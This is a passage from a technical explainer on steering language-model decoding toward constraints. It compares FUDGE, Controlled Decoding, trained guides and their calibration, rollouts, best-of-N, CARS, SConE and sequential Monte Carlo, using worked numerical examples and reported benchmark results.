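| PPLM | 0 | 61 | 0.48 | 43 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 71 | 0.59 | 41 |

FUDGE produced a correct couplet twice as often as fine-tuning, but it had the highest perplexity of the four methods, and an automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44. PPLM never produced a correct couplet. Yang and Klein suspect that this is because its predictors use the base model's top hidden layer, from which meter and rhyme are hard to extract. Shakespeare's own second lines passed only 45% of the time, because the checker rejects loose rhymes, archaic pronunciations and words missing from its dictionary. Yang and Klein point out that a system that checks meter and rhyme at every word could reach 100%,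 so the task doesn't require a learned guide, but it served as a test with clear answers.

The statistical evidence for FUDGE's lead over PPLM on topics was weaker (p = 0.04), but human raters also favored FUDGE, judging 74% of its texts to be on topic compared with 45% of PPLM's. They rated FUDGE's texts slightly more fluent as well. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate all 420 texts, while PPLM took a few hours. The fine-tuned model's low perplexity is misleading, because the model often repeated the listed words. A baseline that only raised the logits of the listed words repeated them even more, and its topic score of 0.14 was lower than that of unsteered GPT-2.

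The third experiment translated informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. With a translation model fine-tuned on such conversations, FUDGE raised the average formality from 0.41 to 0.48, as rated by another classifier. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, stayed about the same (22.0 and 22.2). Rewriting the finished translations with a separate style model raised formality to 0.97, but BLEU fell to 9.6 because the rewrites lost much of the meaning. Many of FUDGE's changes only corrected capitalization or punctuation. The gain may be small because the training texts were a poor match. A translation model also has little freedom in what to write next.

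Yang and Klein state that FUDGE cannot guarantee the desired attribute, because the classifier is an approximation and scores only the shortlisted tokens. As with GeDi, the guide and the base model must share a tokenizer.

### Guides as value functions

In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the expected final reward from an intermediate state. If the reward is 1 when the constraint is satisfied and 0 otherwise, the value of a prefix under the base model is Φ\*, so FUDGE's classifier is an estimated value function. Most later work on guides uses reinforcement learning terms because its rewards tend to be graded scores from a model of human preferences.

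Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, call their guide a prefix scorer. At each step they look for the next-token distribution that maximizes λ times the expected gain in value, minus the KL divergence from the base model. The solution makes the probability of token v proportional to

p(v | s) · exp(λ V(sv)),

where V(sv) is the value of the lengthened prefix and λ sets the strength of the steering.

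For a yes/no constraint, the exact rule depends on the ratio between the candidates' expected future potentials, whereas the exponential depends on their difference. If two candidates have a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of success, the exact rule multiplies the odds in favor of the better one by 9, and the exponential does the same when λ is about 2.75. If the chances are 0.01 and 0.09, the exact factor is still 9, but the exponential factor with the same λ is only about 1.25. A λ tuned on easy prompts will therefore steer too weakly when success is unlikely.

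A reward can also be the logarithm of a score, as in the paper's experiments on helpful and harmless dialogue. With λ = 1, exponentiating the average reward gives the geometric mean of the scores. If half of the completions score 0.9 and half 0.1, the exact rule uses their average, 0.5, while the geometric mean is 0.3. The geometric mean therefore penalizes tokens with uncertain outcomes. It also rules out yes/no constraints, since a single failed completion would make it zero.

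The paper compares two ways to train the scorer. One, CD-FUDGE, minimizes the squared error between each prefix's score and the reward of the complete text it came from. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, if the texts are sampled from the base model and regularity conditions hold, this training converges to a stationary point of the ideal loss, which compares the score with the true value.

The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and CD-Q uses this average as the training target. In the earlier two-token example, the target for the empty prefix is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. CD-FUDGE would instead use zeros and ones that average 0.26 as targets for that prefix. CD-Q uses the actual reward only at the end of a text. It can train on texts from any source, but it needs the base model's probabilities during training, and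 errors in the scores of long prefixes carry over into the targets for shorter ones.

In a test that rewarded long responses, CD-FUDGE's predictions of length were much noisier than CD-Q's. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) attributes such noise to the shared label, because one observed reward gives little information about what each prefix contributed. The paper instead fits an aggregate of the predictions along a text to that text's reward, and reports better value estimates and steering. The shared label is still correct on average for texts from the base model, so more samples should also reduce the noise.

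### Choosing tokens or blocks

A prefix scorer can also choose between longer pieces of text. In the blockwise version of Controlled Decoding, the base model generates K alternative continuations of M tokens each. The program keeps the one with the highest score and repeats from there. The scorer evaluates only K prefixes per block, but the base model generates K times as many tokens as the final text contains.

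On the length task, blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 gave about the same length and KL divergence as drawing 50 complete responses and keeping the longest. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse, which Mudgal and colleagues attribute to its noisy predictions. Picking the highest-scoring candidate is sensitive to noise because that candidate is often the one whose score is most inflated. Sampling in proportion to the scores would be less sensitive to noise.

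Token-by-token steering did little for helpfulness and harmlessness. Blockwise steering helped substantially with both scorers, though less than choosing among complete responses. The scorers' quality may be one reason. They ranked pairs of complete responses the same way as human raters about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training labels. A complete response has no remaining text to predict, so part of the scorers' error came from learning the reward itself. Longer blocks generally worked better, up to 32 tokens, the longest size tested.

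Because the scorers are separate from the base model, users can change the mix of rewards without retraining. Steering toward helpfulness alone made responses longer. Subtracting a length reward brought them back to normal length but made them somewhat less helpful. A scorer trained for the smallest PaLM 2 model also worked with two larger ones. This is somewhat surprising, because the value of a prefix depends on which model continues it, but models from the same family may write similar enough continuations for the scorer's rankings to still hold.

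### Prefixes that only steering produces

A guide trained on base-model texts learns from the right continuations, but its training prefixes may differ from those it scores during steering. Steering produces prefixes that the base model seldom generates, so the guide has few examples of them to learn from. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training in rounds. The first guide learns from four base-model responses per prompt. It then steers the base model, and the resulting texts become training data for the next guide.

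They tested two rounds on summarization, dialogue and instruction following. In the summarization test, a guide built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 steered the 3-billion-parameter version. The method achieved higher rewards than a FUDGE-style guide and other baselines on all three tasks. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its dialogue responses to the unsteered model's 77.5% of the time, though that figure doesn't measure its lead over other guides.

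When a guide is trained on steered texts, the labels describe what the steered model achieves rather than what the base model would achieve. In the two-token example, perfect steering makes every text satisfy the constraint, so every label is 1. A guide trained on these texts alone would predict 1 after both A and B, which gives no guidance. Liu, Li and colleagues aim for the value under the optimal steered model, so these labels suit their purpose, but the exact rule needs the value under the base model. To estimate that value, one can take prefixes from steered texts and let the base model finish them. CD-Q's loss also avoids the problem, since it weights the next tokens by the base model's probabilities whatever the source of the text.

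When a guide fails this way, its predictions rise as the guided text grows, but an independent check of the finished texts finds fewer successes than predicted. Checking the guide on held-out texts from the base model won't reveal the failure.

### Good rankings, wrong probabilities

A guide can rank texts well and still give inaccurate probabilities. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) trained guides to predict whether a chatbot's finished response would be safe. Each guide was a three-layer network that took its base model's hidden states as input (the base models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). The guides scored a random safe response higher than a random unsafe one about 95% of the time (an ROC-AUC of about 0.95), but their predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.13 to 0.20 on average.

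In the two-token example, errors of only 0.05 raised A's share from 31% to 41%, although the guide still ranked B above A. The usual remedy is to compare the predictions with outcomes on new texts from the base model and adjust the predictions to match.

Even a high ROC-AUC is limited evidence that a guide steers well, because it compares responses to different prompts, while steering depends on comparing candidate tokens after the same prefix. A guide that only recognized dangerous questions would have a good ROC-AUC but would give every candidate token the same score. Results on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm, are somewhat consistent with this concern. ROC-AUC was already 0.952 in the first quarter of a response and rose only to 0.962 in the last.

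*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, a guide that is correct but one token late. When token v follows prefix s, the guide's score is the true value of s alone. This score is the same for every v, so it cancels when the probabilities are renormalized, and the model samples as if it were unsteered. Scoring several candidate tokens after the same prefix, and comparing the scores with the outcomes of the base model's completions, would reveal both problems.

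Einbinder and colleagues depend less on exact probabilities by using the guide as a filter, which removes tokens with a predicted value below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. To set c, they take held-out base-model responses that were safe and record the lowest predicted value each one reached at any point. They then choose c so that only a small share α of these minima fall below it. With a slight correction for sample size, this guarantees that the filter interferes with at most a share α of safe responses on average, however badly calibrated the guide is.

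The filter does not sample from the target distribution. In the two-token example, it would never choose A with c = 0.5, and it would leave A's probability at 80% with c = 0.05. It suits someone who mainly wants to leave acceptable responses unchanged.

Einbinder and colleagues also compared the filter with a version of Controlled Decoding that used the same guide:

| Dataset | Unsteered | Controlled Decoding | Filter |
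|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% harmless | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

They then added random noise to the guide's predictions, and the filter still did better in 14 of 15 settings, counting those without noise. They argue that an exponential amplifies errors in the guide, but this experiment is weak evidence for that because it set λ to 0.2. At that setting, values between 0 and 1 change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22, so the filter was compared with very mild steering. Many of the differences are also within about two standard errors.

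### Rare labels

When the base model seldom satisfies the constraint, few of its texts can serve as positive training examples. If one text in 435 succeeds, as in the earlier task of including the word "amazing", 10,000 samples contain about 23 successes. A guide can then reach 99.8% accuracy by always predicting failure. Such a guide gives all candidates nearly the same score, so the steered text looks like unsteered text.

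The same happens, less severely, when failures are rare. Over the first quarter of each BeaverTails response, Einbinder and colleagues' guide was right 93% of the time at a cutoff of 0.5, but it caught only 53% of the unsafe responses. Labelling every response safe would have been right almost 90% of the time, so recall on the rare class is more informative than accuracy.

A common fix is to balance the training data or give the rare class more weight, but this distorts the predicted probabilities. If 1% of texts succeed and the training set is rebalanced to contain equal numbers of successes and failures, the odds of success rise 99-fold. A prefix with a true 1% chance of success is then predicted to have a 50% chance, and one with a true 10% chance is predicted to have a 92% chance. The second prefix should get ten times the weight of the first, but it gets less than twice as much. Dividing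 the predicted odds by 99 before decoding restores the original ratio.

Einbinder and colleagues gave unsafe examples a weight of 0.7 and safe ones 0.3. This weighting alone would make a guide predict about 0.79 when the true probability of safety is 0.9. Their loss also reduced the weight of easy examples, which distorts the probabilities further. The correction for rare labels may therefore explain part of their guides' poor calibration. The distortion does little harm in a filter whose threshold is chosen from data, but anyone who multiplies the predictions into the base model's probabilities has to undo it.

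### Small errors over long texts

Guides that are nearly right at every step can still go wrong over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a base model that picks a, b or c at random and a constraint that forbids c. The correct output is a random mixture of a and b. Suppose the guide is exact except that it scores a prefix 10% too high whenever the last letter is a. The steered model then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

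Every text still satisfies the constraint, so a success rate would not reveal the surplus of a's. This surplus grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the natural variation in the number of a's grows only with the square root of the length. The total variation distance from the target distribution is about 0.12 for texts of 40 letters, 0.37 for 400 and 0.87 for 4,000. Real text would similarly drift slowly toward phrases that the guide scores slightly too high. Rohatgi and colleagues address this by letting the sampler delete tokens as well as add them, which takes more computation.

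The errors do not build up in this way if the guide is consistent, meaning that its score for each prefix equals the average of its scores one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Such a guide is exactly right for a slightly different potential, so decoding with it samples from a slightly different target distribution. CD-Q's loss pushes the guide toward consistency but does not guarantee it. FUDGE trains its classifier on each prefix separately, so only the data push it toward consistency.

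## Estimating by sampling: best-of-N, rollouts and simulated continuations

The alternative to training a guide is to sample continuations from the base model and check whether they satisfy the constraint. This works immediately for a new constraint, and the continuations come from the model being steered. But it requires generating a lot of text. A handful of continuations gives only a rough estimate of the chance of success, and if success is rare, they may all fail.

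### Best-of-N: judging only finished texts

Best-of-N draws N complete texts from the base model, scores each with the potential Φ, and returns the one with the highest score. It makes no forecasts because it scores only complete texts. The draws are independent, so they can run in parallel, and the checker runs only N times.

For a yes/no constraint, best-of-N is rejection sampling with a limit on the number of tries. At least one of the N texts satisfies the constraint with probability 1 − (1 − Z)^N. In the two-token example, where Z is 0.26, that is 70% for N = 4 and 95% for N = 10. If the program picks at random among the texts that pass, its successful outputs follow the target distribution exactly. The method works poorly when few texts satisfy the constraint. In the earlier task of including the word "amazing", one text in 435 succeeds, so ten draws contain a success only 2.3% of the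 time, and a 95% chance of success takes about 1,300 draws.

With a graded potential, best-of-N favors high scores more than the target distribution does. Suppose half of the base model's texts score 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The target distribution gives the better half 75% of the probability, but the best of ten comes from that half 99.9% of the time. Choosing one of the ten with probability proportional to its score would select from the better half about 73% of the time, and this figure approaches 75% as N grows.

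However, best-of-N cannot move the output very far from the base model. The KL divergence between the two is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10 and 3.6 for N = 100. This bound helps keep the text fluent, but it also limits how much extra draws can improve control.

### Rollouts for each candidate token

Rollouts apply the same check to unfinished texts. For each candidate token v after prefix s, the program appends v, lets the base model finish the text M times, and averages the scores of the finished texts x₁, …, x_M:

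Φ̂(sv) = [Φ(x₁) + … + Φ(x_M)] / M.

It then multiplies v's base probability by this average and renormalizes over the candidates, as in the exact rule.

The estimate is unbiased, or right on average, for any M. Its variance is the variance of a single score divided by M, or q(1 − q)/M for a yes/no constraint with success probability q. The relative error matters more, because renormalizing leaves only the ratios between candidates. The relative standard error is √((1 − q)/(qM)). Reducing it to 10% takes 100 rollouts if q is 0.5, but 9,900 if q is 0.01.

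Few people would run 9,900 rollouts per candidate, and with a small number, an unbiased estimate of Φ\* can still produce biased next-token probabilities. In the two-token example, four rollouts after A all fail 66% of the time, and the sampler then rules A out. If at least one succeeds, the estimate is 0.25 or more, at least two and a half times the true value of 0.1. These errors do not balance out after renormalization. Averaged over all possible results, a sampler with four rollouts per token picks A 19% of the time, and one with ten picks it 25% of the time, while the correct share is 31%. The bias is against A, the token that seldom succeeds.

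With rarer constraints, every rollout may fail, leaving no basis for ranking the candidates. If there are 20 candidates with four rollouts each, and each rollout has a 1% chance of success, all 80 fail 45% of the time. A graded score, such as a classifier's probability, helps somewhat because even a poor text gets a score above zero. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Yidou-Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) describes both sampled and trained estimates as slow and unreliable for rare attributes.

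Rollouts also take a lot of compute. Suppose a text is 100 tokens long and each step uses four rollouts for each of 20 candidates, or 80 rollouts in total. Each rollout runs to the end of the text, so it is 99 tokens long at the first step, 98 at the second, and so on. The total is 80 × (99 + 98 + … + 0) = 396,000 generated tokens. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of generated tokens.

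The same compute would generate about 4,000 complete texts. If one in 435 satisfies the constraint, about nine would succeed, and each would be an exact sample from the target distribution. Rollouts at this setting take less compute than rejection sampling only when fewer than about one text in 4,000 succeeds, and at that rate all four rollouts from an early prefix would almost always fail. The plain version is therefore hard to justify for yes/no constraints. Using fewer candidates, a smaller model for the rollouts, or a forecast only every few dozen tokens would reduce the compute, but a smaller model brings back the problem that its continuations differ from the base model's.

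### Lower variance from the same samples

The base model computes a probability for every possible token at each position, but a sampled text contains only one of them. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities of the tokens that weren't sampled to improve estimates of averages over a model's texts, such as Z, the average score of the base model's texts.

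They start from two standard estimators. Monte Carlo estimation is the plain average used for rollouts. Importance sampling draws texts from another distribution, q, and multiplies each score by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the change. Like Monte Carlo estimation, it is unbiased, and its variance is lowest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) times the absolute value of the score. For a non-negative score, this q is the target distribution itself, which we can't sample from directly.

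Their own estimator also needs a function h that scores prefixes. (The paper calls h a potential, but it plays the part of a guide, not of Φ.) For each prefix s of a sampled text, from the empty prefix to the full text, the program computes

d(s) = Σ p(v | s) h(sv) − h(s), summed over all possible next tokens v.

If v ends the text, the text's actual score replaces h(sv). For each sampled text, we add h of the empty prefix to the sum of d(s) along the text, then average the results over all the sampled texts. This estimate is unbiased for any h. If h equals Φ\*, every d(s) is zero and the estimate is always exactly Z.

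Even a mediocre h greatly reduces the variance. Consider the guide from earlier that predicts 0.15 after A instead of 0.1, and 0.85 after B instead of 0.9. Weighted by the probabilities of A and B, its predictions average 0.29. A text that begins with A adds a correction of 0.1 − 0.15, giving 0.24, and one that begins with B adds 0.9 − 0.85, giving 0.34. Without the guide, each text would contribute 0 or 1. The mean is still 0.26, but the variance falls from 0.192 to 0.0016, so one text gives as precise an estimate as 120 did before. The guide's errors add only a little variance here, whereas they bias the output when the guide steers the model directly.

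However, the program needs h for every possible next token at each prefix, which takes little compute with a guide like GeDi and a lot with one like FUDGE.

The gains depend on the quantity being estimated. In one experiment, Re and colleagues estimated how often GPT-2 writes particular phrases. At each position, their estimator computes the probability that the phrase would start there, so it doesn't have to wait for the phrase to occur. For half of the 3,700 phrases with sufficiently precise measurements, it matched the precision of plain sampling with at most 1.3% of the computation. It also estimated frequencies for phrases of seven or more tokens, which never appeared in four million ordinary samples.

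For the readability of whole stories, a learned h lowered the variance of an existing importance-sampling method by a median of only 12%. With 6.68 million generated stories, that was still equivalent to generating about 900,000 more. It makes sense that the reduction was smaller than for phrases, since a single position reveals little about a story's overall readability compared with what it reveals about a phrase. Tone is probably more like readability in this respect. The paper also trains h on separate samples from those it evaluates, because using the same ones can bias the estimate. It does not use the estimator to steer, but others could use it unchanged to estimate how often a base model meets a constraint.

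### Remembering failed samples

When the constraint is a grammar, the probabilities of unsampled tokens are also useful for steering. At each step the parser identifies the forbidden tokens, and the base model has already computed their probabilities. Summing these at each prefix of a sampled text gives the probability that the next token violates the grammar.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), stores this information. It begins as plain masking, with an estimate of 1 for every prefix that the grammar allows. After each finished text, it works backward from the last token, replacing each prefix's estimate with the average of the estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, with zero for forbidden tokens. The next text uses the updated estimates. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below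 the true values and converge to them.

In the two-token example, the first text has an 80% probability of starting with A. If it does, ASAp finds that 90% of the probability after A goes to texts that violate the constraint, and lowers A's estimate from 1 to 0.1. B's estimate is still 1, so the probability of starting with A drops to 0.08/0.28, or 29%. Once a text has also started with B, the estimates are exact and the probability of starting with A is 31%.

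Real grammars have far more prefixes than this, and ASAp's estimates can be slow to converge to the correct values. The early texts can be badly skewed. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to discover each error before it can avoid it, so it slows down when there are many different errors. In a comparison by Özgü and colleagues, ASAp was up to 20 times slower than plain masking, and its output was on average further from the target distribution.

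*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (CARS; Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) removes this early bias by combining the memory with rejection. CARS chooses tokens using the stored estimates but does not force the text to stay valid. If the text violates the constraint, CARS discards it and starts again. Whether or not the text succeeds, CARS records every forbidden token at each valid prefix the text passed through. It removes probability only from continuations that cannot lead to a valid text, so every accepted text, including the first, follows the target distribution exactly.

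In the two-token example, the first draw with CARS succeeds 26% of the time. After one text has passed through A, the next begins with A 29% of the time and with B 71% of the time, as under ASAp. Texts that begin with A now always succeed, but CARS still rejects a tenth of those that begin with B. The success rate is therefore 93%, and 31% of the accepted texts begin with A. ASAp would have masked the violations after B, so 29% of its texts would begin with A.

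An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, remembers only the failure itself. Parys and colleagues illustrate the gap with a grammar for sums such as 1+0+1 and a failed sample that begins "0++". Ruling out that beginning removes 9% of the probability in their example. Ruling out the other forbidden tokens along the way as well removes more than 60%. The number of texts that each method had to generate per valid text shows how much this matters in practice:

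| Task | Rejection sampling | Adaptive rejection sampling | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| XML files for software testing | more than 20 | more than 20 | 4.4 |
| Molecules in a text notation | 7.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The generated SQL queries returned the right result 57.8% of the time with CARS and 52.5% with masking. Plain rejection sampling reached 57.6%, so the gain over masking comes from sampling the target distribution. CARS needs about half as many draws as rejection sampling.

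An exact sampler is not always necessary. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, an approximate method that starts from a valid text and revises it repeatedly. When Parys and colleagues tested a program with generated XML files, the files from this method reached 7,965 lines of the program's code, compared with 7,985 for CARS, which is exact, and 7,115 for masking.

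CARS works badly when violations appear late and have no early prefix in common. If the text must have a certain token in position 20, each failure rules out only one of a vast number of ways to write the first 19. On a benchmark of SQL test files, with the grammar included in the prompt, no exact method produced 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts. Constraints on tone are even harder, because a program can rarely prove that every continuation of a prefix will fail. The memory is also specific to one prompt, so CARS is best suited to generating many outputs from the same prompt.

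Özgü and colleagues avoid starting over by turning the samples into a small guide called SHIM. They draw 1,000 unconstrained completions per grammar and label every token by whether the finished output parses, much as in FUDGE. A logistic regression or a small neural network then predicts the label from the candidate token and the current states of the parser and the lexer, which splits text into grammatical units. SHIM gives the same estimate to all prefixes in the same state, including new ones, whereas ASAp and CARS store an estimate for each prefix they have seen.

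This is an approximation, since the base model may continue two such prefixes differently. But SHIM's KL divergence from the target distribution was four to five times lower than masking's, and SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. In a small pilot, CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return its first valid text. Drawing the samples once is the better choice for a service that uses one grammar for many different prompts.

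### Asking a language model for the forecast

A parser can't check tone or factual accuracy. *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation* (Tu, Yavuz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model instead of rollouts to score how well a prefix fits a description of the constraint. If the text must contain certain words, the description might be "This will be a sentence with these concepts: run team field drill". The score R is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the description after the prefix. In the keyword and question-answering tasks, beam search then looks for the text with the highest log-probability plus λR.

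R measures how well a sentence follows from a prefix, not the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint. The weight λ therefore needs tuning for each task, and there is no reason to expect the ratios between candidates to match those of Φ\*.

Tu and colleagues also tested the score on its own. Models were good at distinguishing a complete sentence with all the required words from one without them. They did much worse on pairs of prefixes that differed only in the last word, which is the comparison that matters for choosing tokens. On these pairs, many open models were right little more than 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

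The effect of a weak signal can still accumulate over many steps. With Falcon-7B-Instruct, the share of required words that appeared in the text rose from 87.5% under ordinary beam search to 93.3%, and with the 40-billion-parameter version it rose from 89.4% to 97.6%. Some of this gain may come from the method also adding the required words to the candidates at every step. On a toxicity test that used sampling, the probability of toxic output from Falcon-7B-Instruct fell from 21.5% to 12.5%, with some loss of diversity. Generating a sentence took 4.8 seconds, compared with 1.5 for beam search, and a long answer took 63 seconds instead of 22. This is about three times slower, but rollouts slow generation much more.

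### SConE: a rough draft and a gradient

Ahmed and colleagues propose SConE (Semantic Control Estimator), which also uses simulated continuations but is meant to get more information from each one. A rollout gives the score of a single text, whereas SConE also estimates the scores of similar texts without generating them.

At each step it takes the base model's ten most probable tokens and drafts a continuation for each. ModernBERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, then revises each draft by resampling several blocks at a time. The draft only has to predict roughly how the text will continue. ModernBERT also estimates which other tokens would fit at each position if the rest of the draft stayed the same. Treating the positions as independent turns these estimates into a distribution over texts that resemble the draft.

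A classifier, called the verifier, scores only the draft. But it reads tokens as vectors (embeddings), and its gradient shows how the score would change if those vectors changed slightly. SConE's estimate is

Φ̂ = Φ(draft) + ∇Φ(draft) · (average embedding of the similar texts − embedding of the draft).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a draft review ends in "terrible" and scores 0.2 for positive sentiment. At that position, ModernBERT gives "terrible" a probability of 0.3, "fine" 0.5 and "great" 0.2. According to the gradient, replacing "terrible" with "fine" would add 0.3 to the score, and replacing it with "great" would add 0.6. The estimate is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.47, whereas a single rollout that ended in "terrible" would have given 0.2.

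The estimates have lower variance but are biased in several ways. The drafts come partly from ModernBERT instead of the base model, and a gradient is accurate only for small changes, while swapping one word for another can be a large change. In the published pseudocode, the estimates also pass through a softmax, so each token's base probability is multiplied by exp(Φ̂) instead of Φ̂. This is the exponential rule of Controlled Decoding with λ = 1, which steers more mildly than the exact rule when the estimates are between 0 and 1. The linear formula can produce values outside that range, so the actual steering may be stronger.

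The main test used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, on 400 prompts, half of them toxic. Each method generated ten continuations of up to 25 tokens per prompt. For best-of-N, each continuation was the best of ten draws. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

| | Prompts with toxic output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.25% | 12.2 |
| Away from toxicity, best-of-N | 2.75% | 15.5 |
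| Away from toxicity, SConE | 0.25% | 14.9 |
| Toward toxicity, best-of-N | 62.5% | 14.0 |
| Toward toxicity, SConE | 93.75% | 23.9 |

In the detoxification test, 11 prompts still led to toxic output with best-of-N and one did with SConE, at similar perplexity. Best-of-N does well here because non-toxic text is common. The methods differ more when the desired text is rare. The unsteered model produced toxic text for 10% of non-toxic prompts. Steering toward toxicity raised this to 37% with best-of-N and 88% with SConE, though SConE's overall perplexity was much higher. The same classifier was used to steer the model and score the results, so these figures measure success by that classifier's labels, which may differ from human judgments.

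The results for positive film reviews are less clear, because the paper's table and text give different scores for best-of-N. In the table, the lowest sentiment score among ten reviews averages 12.8 out of 100 for the unsteered model, 15.2 for best-of-N and 84.5 for SConE. In the text, the best-of-N figure is 70.8, which would cut SConE's lead from 69 points to about 14. The text's figure is more plausible, because unsteered reviews vary widely in score, so keeping the best of ten should raise the average far more than the table's increase from 57.1 to 60.7. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Ahmed and colleagues no longer say that the output satisfies the constraint more than 95% of the time.

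Best-of-N also drew only ten samples in this comparison. SConE ran two drafting chains per prefix, each starting from 25 tokens sampled from the base model. If it did this for all ten candidates, each output token required about 500 base-model tokens, not counting ModernBERT's revisions. A 25-token text would then require 12,500 tokens, enough for best-of-500. Anyone choosing between the two methods should compare them at equal running time on their own constraint.

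## Sequential Monte Carlo: extending, weighting and resampling many prefixes

Steering by rollouts discards most of the generated text, because each completion only helps to choose a single token. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead keeps the text it samples. It extends many prefixes in parallel, gives each a weight, and occasionally replaces low-weight prefixes with copies of high-weight ones. The weights also correct for bias in how the program picks tokens, including bias from masking. Engineers have used the method, often called particle filtering, since the 1990s for problems such as locating a robot from noisy sensor readings.

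### Importance sampling

SMC builds on importance sampling, which can produce samples as well as estimate averages. The program draws N complete texts, or particles, from a proposal q. Each particle x gets the importance weight

w(x) = p(x) Φ(x) / q(x),

and the program outputs one particle with probability proportional to its weight. If the proposal generates a text twice as often as it should relative to the others, the weight is half as large and the two effects cancel. The program doesn't need to know Z, which would divide all the weights by the same number.

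Locally constrained decoding is a convenient proposal, since it spends no particles on texts that the mask can rule out. Write L(s) for the total base-model probability of the tokens that the mask allows after prefix s. Masked decoding draws an allowed token v with probability p(v | s) / L(s). For a text with prefixes s₀ (empty), s₁, s₂ and so on, multiplying these probabilities gives

q(x) = p(x) / [L(s₀) · L(s₁) · L(s₂) · …].

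Putting this into the formula for the weight cancels p(x):

w(x) = L(s₀) · L(s₁) · L(s₂) · … · Φ(x).

At each step, the mask scales the probabilities of the allowed tokens up by 1/L(s), and the weight corrects for this by multiplying by L(s). A text with one step where the mask left only 10% of the probability therefore counts a tenth as much as a text for which the mask removed nothing. The correction takes almost no extra computation, because renormalizing after masking already requires L(s). If the mask enforces the whole constraint, Φ(x) is 1 for every particle. Otherwise, Φ(x) accounts for the parts of the constraint that the mask couldn't check.

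In the two-token example, the mask removes nothing at the first step, so L is 1 there. At the second step it is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Suppose that eight of ten particles start with A and two with B, as the base probabilities would suggest:

| | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | 8 | 2 |
| Weight of each | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total weight | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Share of the total | 31% | 69% |

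The weights bring A's share back from 80% to the correct 31%. The average weight is 2.6/10 = 0.26, which is Z.

The numbers won't always be this neat. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, but that the weighted particles match the target distribution only in the limit of many particles. With ten particles, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none starts with B, in which case the output must start with A. Averaged over all possible draws, the output starts with A 39% of the time with ten particles and 31.4% of the time with 100, compared with the exact 30.8%.

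The usual measure of how well the particles represent the target is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals N when all the weights are the same and 1 when one particle has all the weight. Here it is 2.6² / (8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²), or about 4, so the ten particles represent the target roughly as well as four draws from it would. However, the measure accounts only for existing particles. If all ten start with A, all the weights are 0.1 and the effective sample size is 10, the maximum, even though texts that make up 69% of the target are missing.

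### The loop: extend, reweight, resample

Importance sampling on complete texts has the same weakness as rejection sampling. A particle that runs into trouble at the fifth token still gets written to the end, and then counts for almost nothing. SMC computes the weights as the text grows and acts on them. It starts with N empty prefixes of weight 1 and repeats three steps until every particle has ended:

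1. Extend: draw the next token of each unfinished particle from the proposal.
2. Reweight: multiply each particle's weight by a factor for the new token.
3. Resample: if the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold, such as N/3, draw N particles from the current ones with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and give each the average weight.

For a masked proposal, the factor in the second step is

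L(s) · h(sv) / h(s),

where h is a score for prefixes that covers whatever the mask can't enforce. For a finished text, h equals Φ. The division by h(s) replaces the old score with the new one. Over a whole text, the intermediate scores therefore cancel and only Φ(x) remains, which makes the final weight the same as in importance sampling (apart from a constant).

The prefix scores thus affect which particles survive but not the distribution that SMC targets. As *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains, h can be chosen freely, provided it is zero only for prefixes whose completions all have zero potential. A good choice reduces the variance of the weights, and the best choice is Φ\*.

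Even rough scores help. Suppose h is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, when the true values are 0.1 and 0.9. After the first token, the eight A particles have a total weight of 1.6, and so do the two B particles. Resampling leaves five of each on average. The next step multiplies the A weights by 0.1/0.2 and the B weights by 0.9/0.8, so A's share of the total weight is again 31%. The effective sample size is now about 8.7 instead of 4, because more of the particles are B, which has most of the target probability. The error in h reduces efficiency somewhat but does not bias the weights. If the same h steered the model directly, as in FUDGE, the model would produce A half the time.

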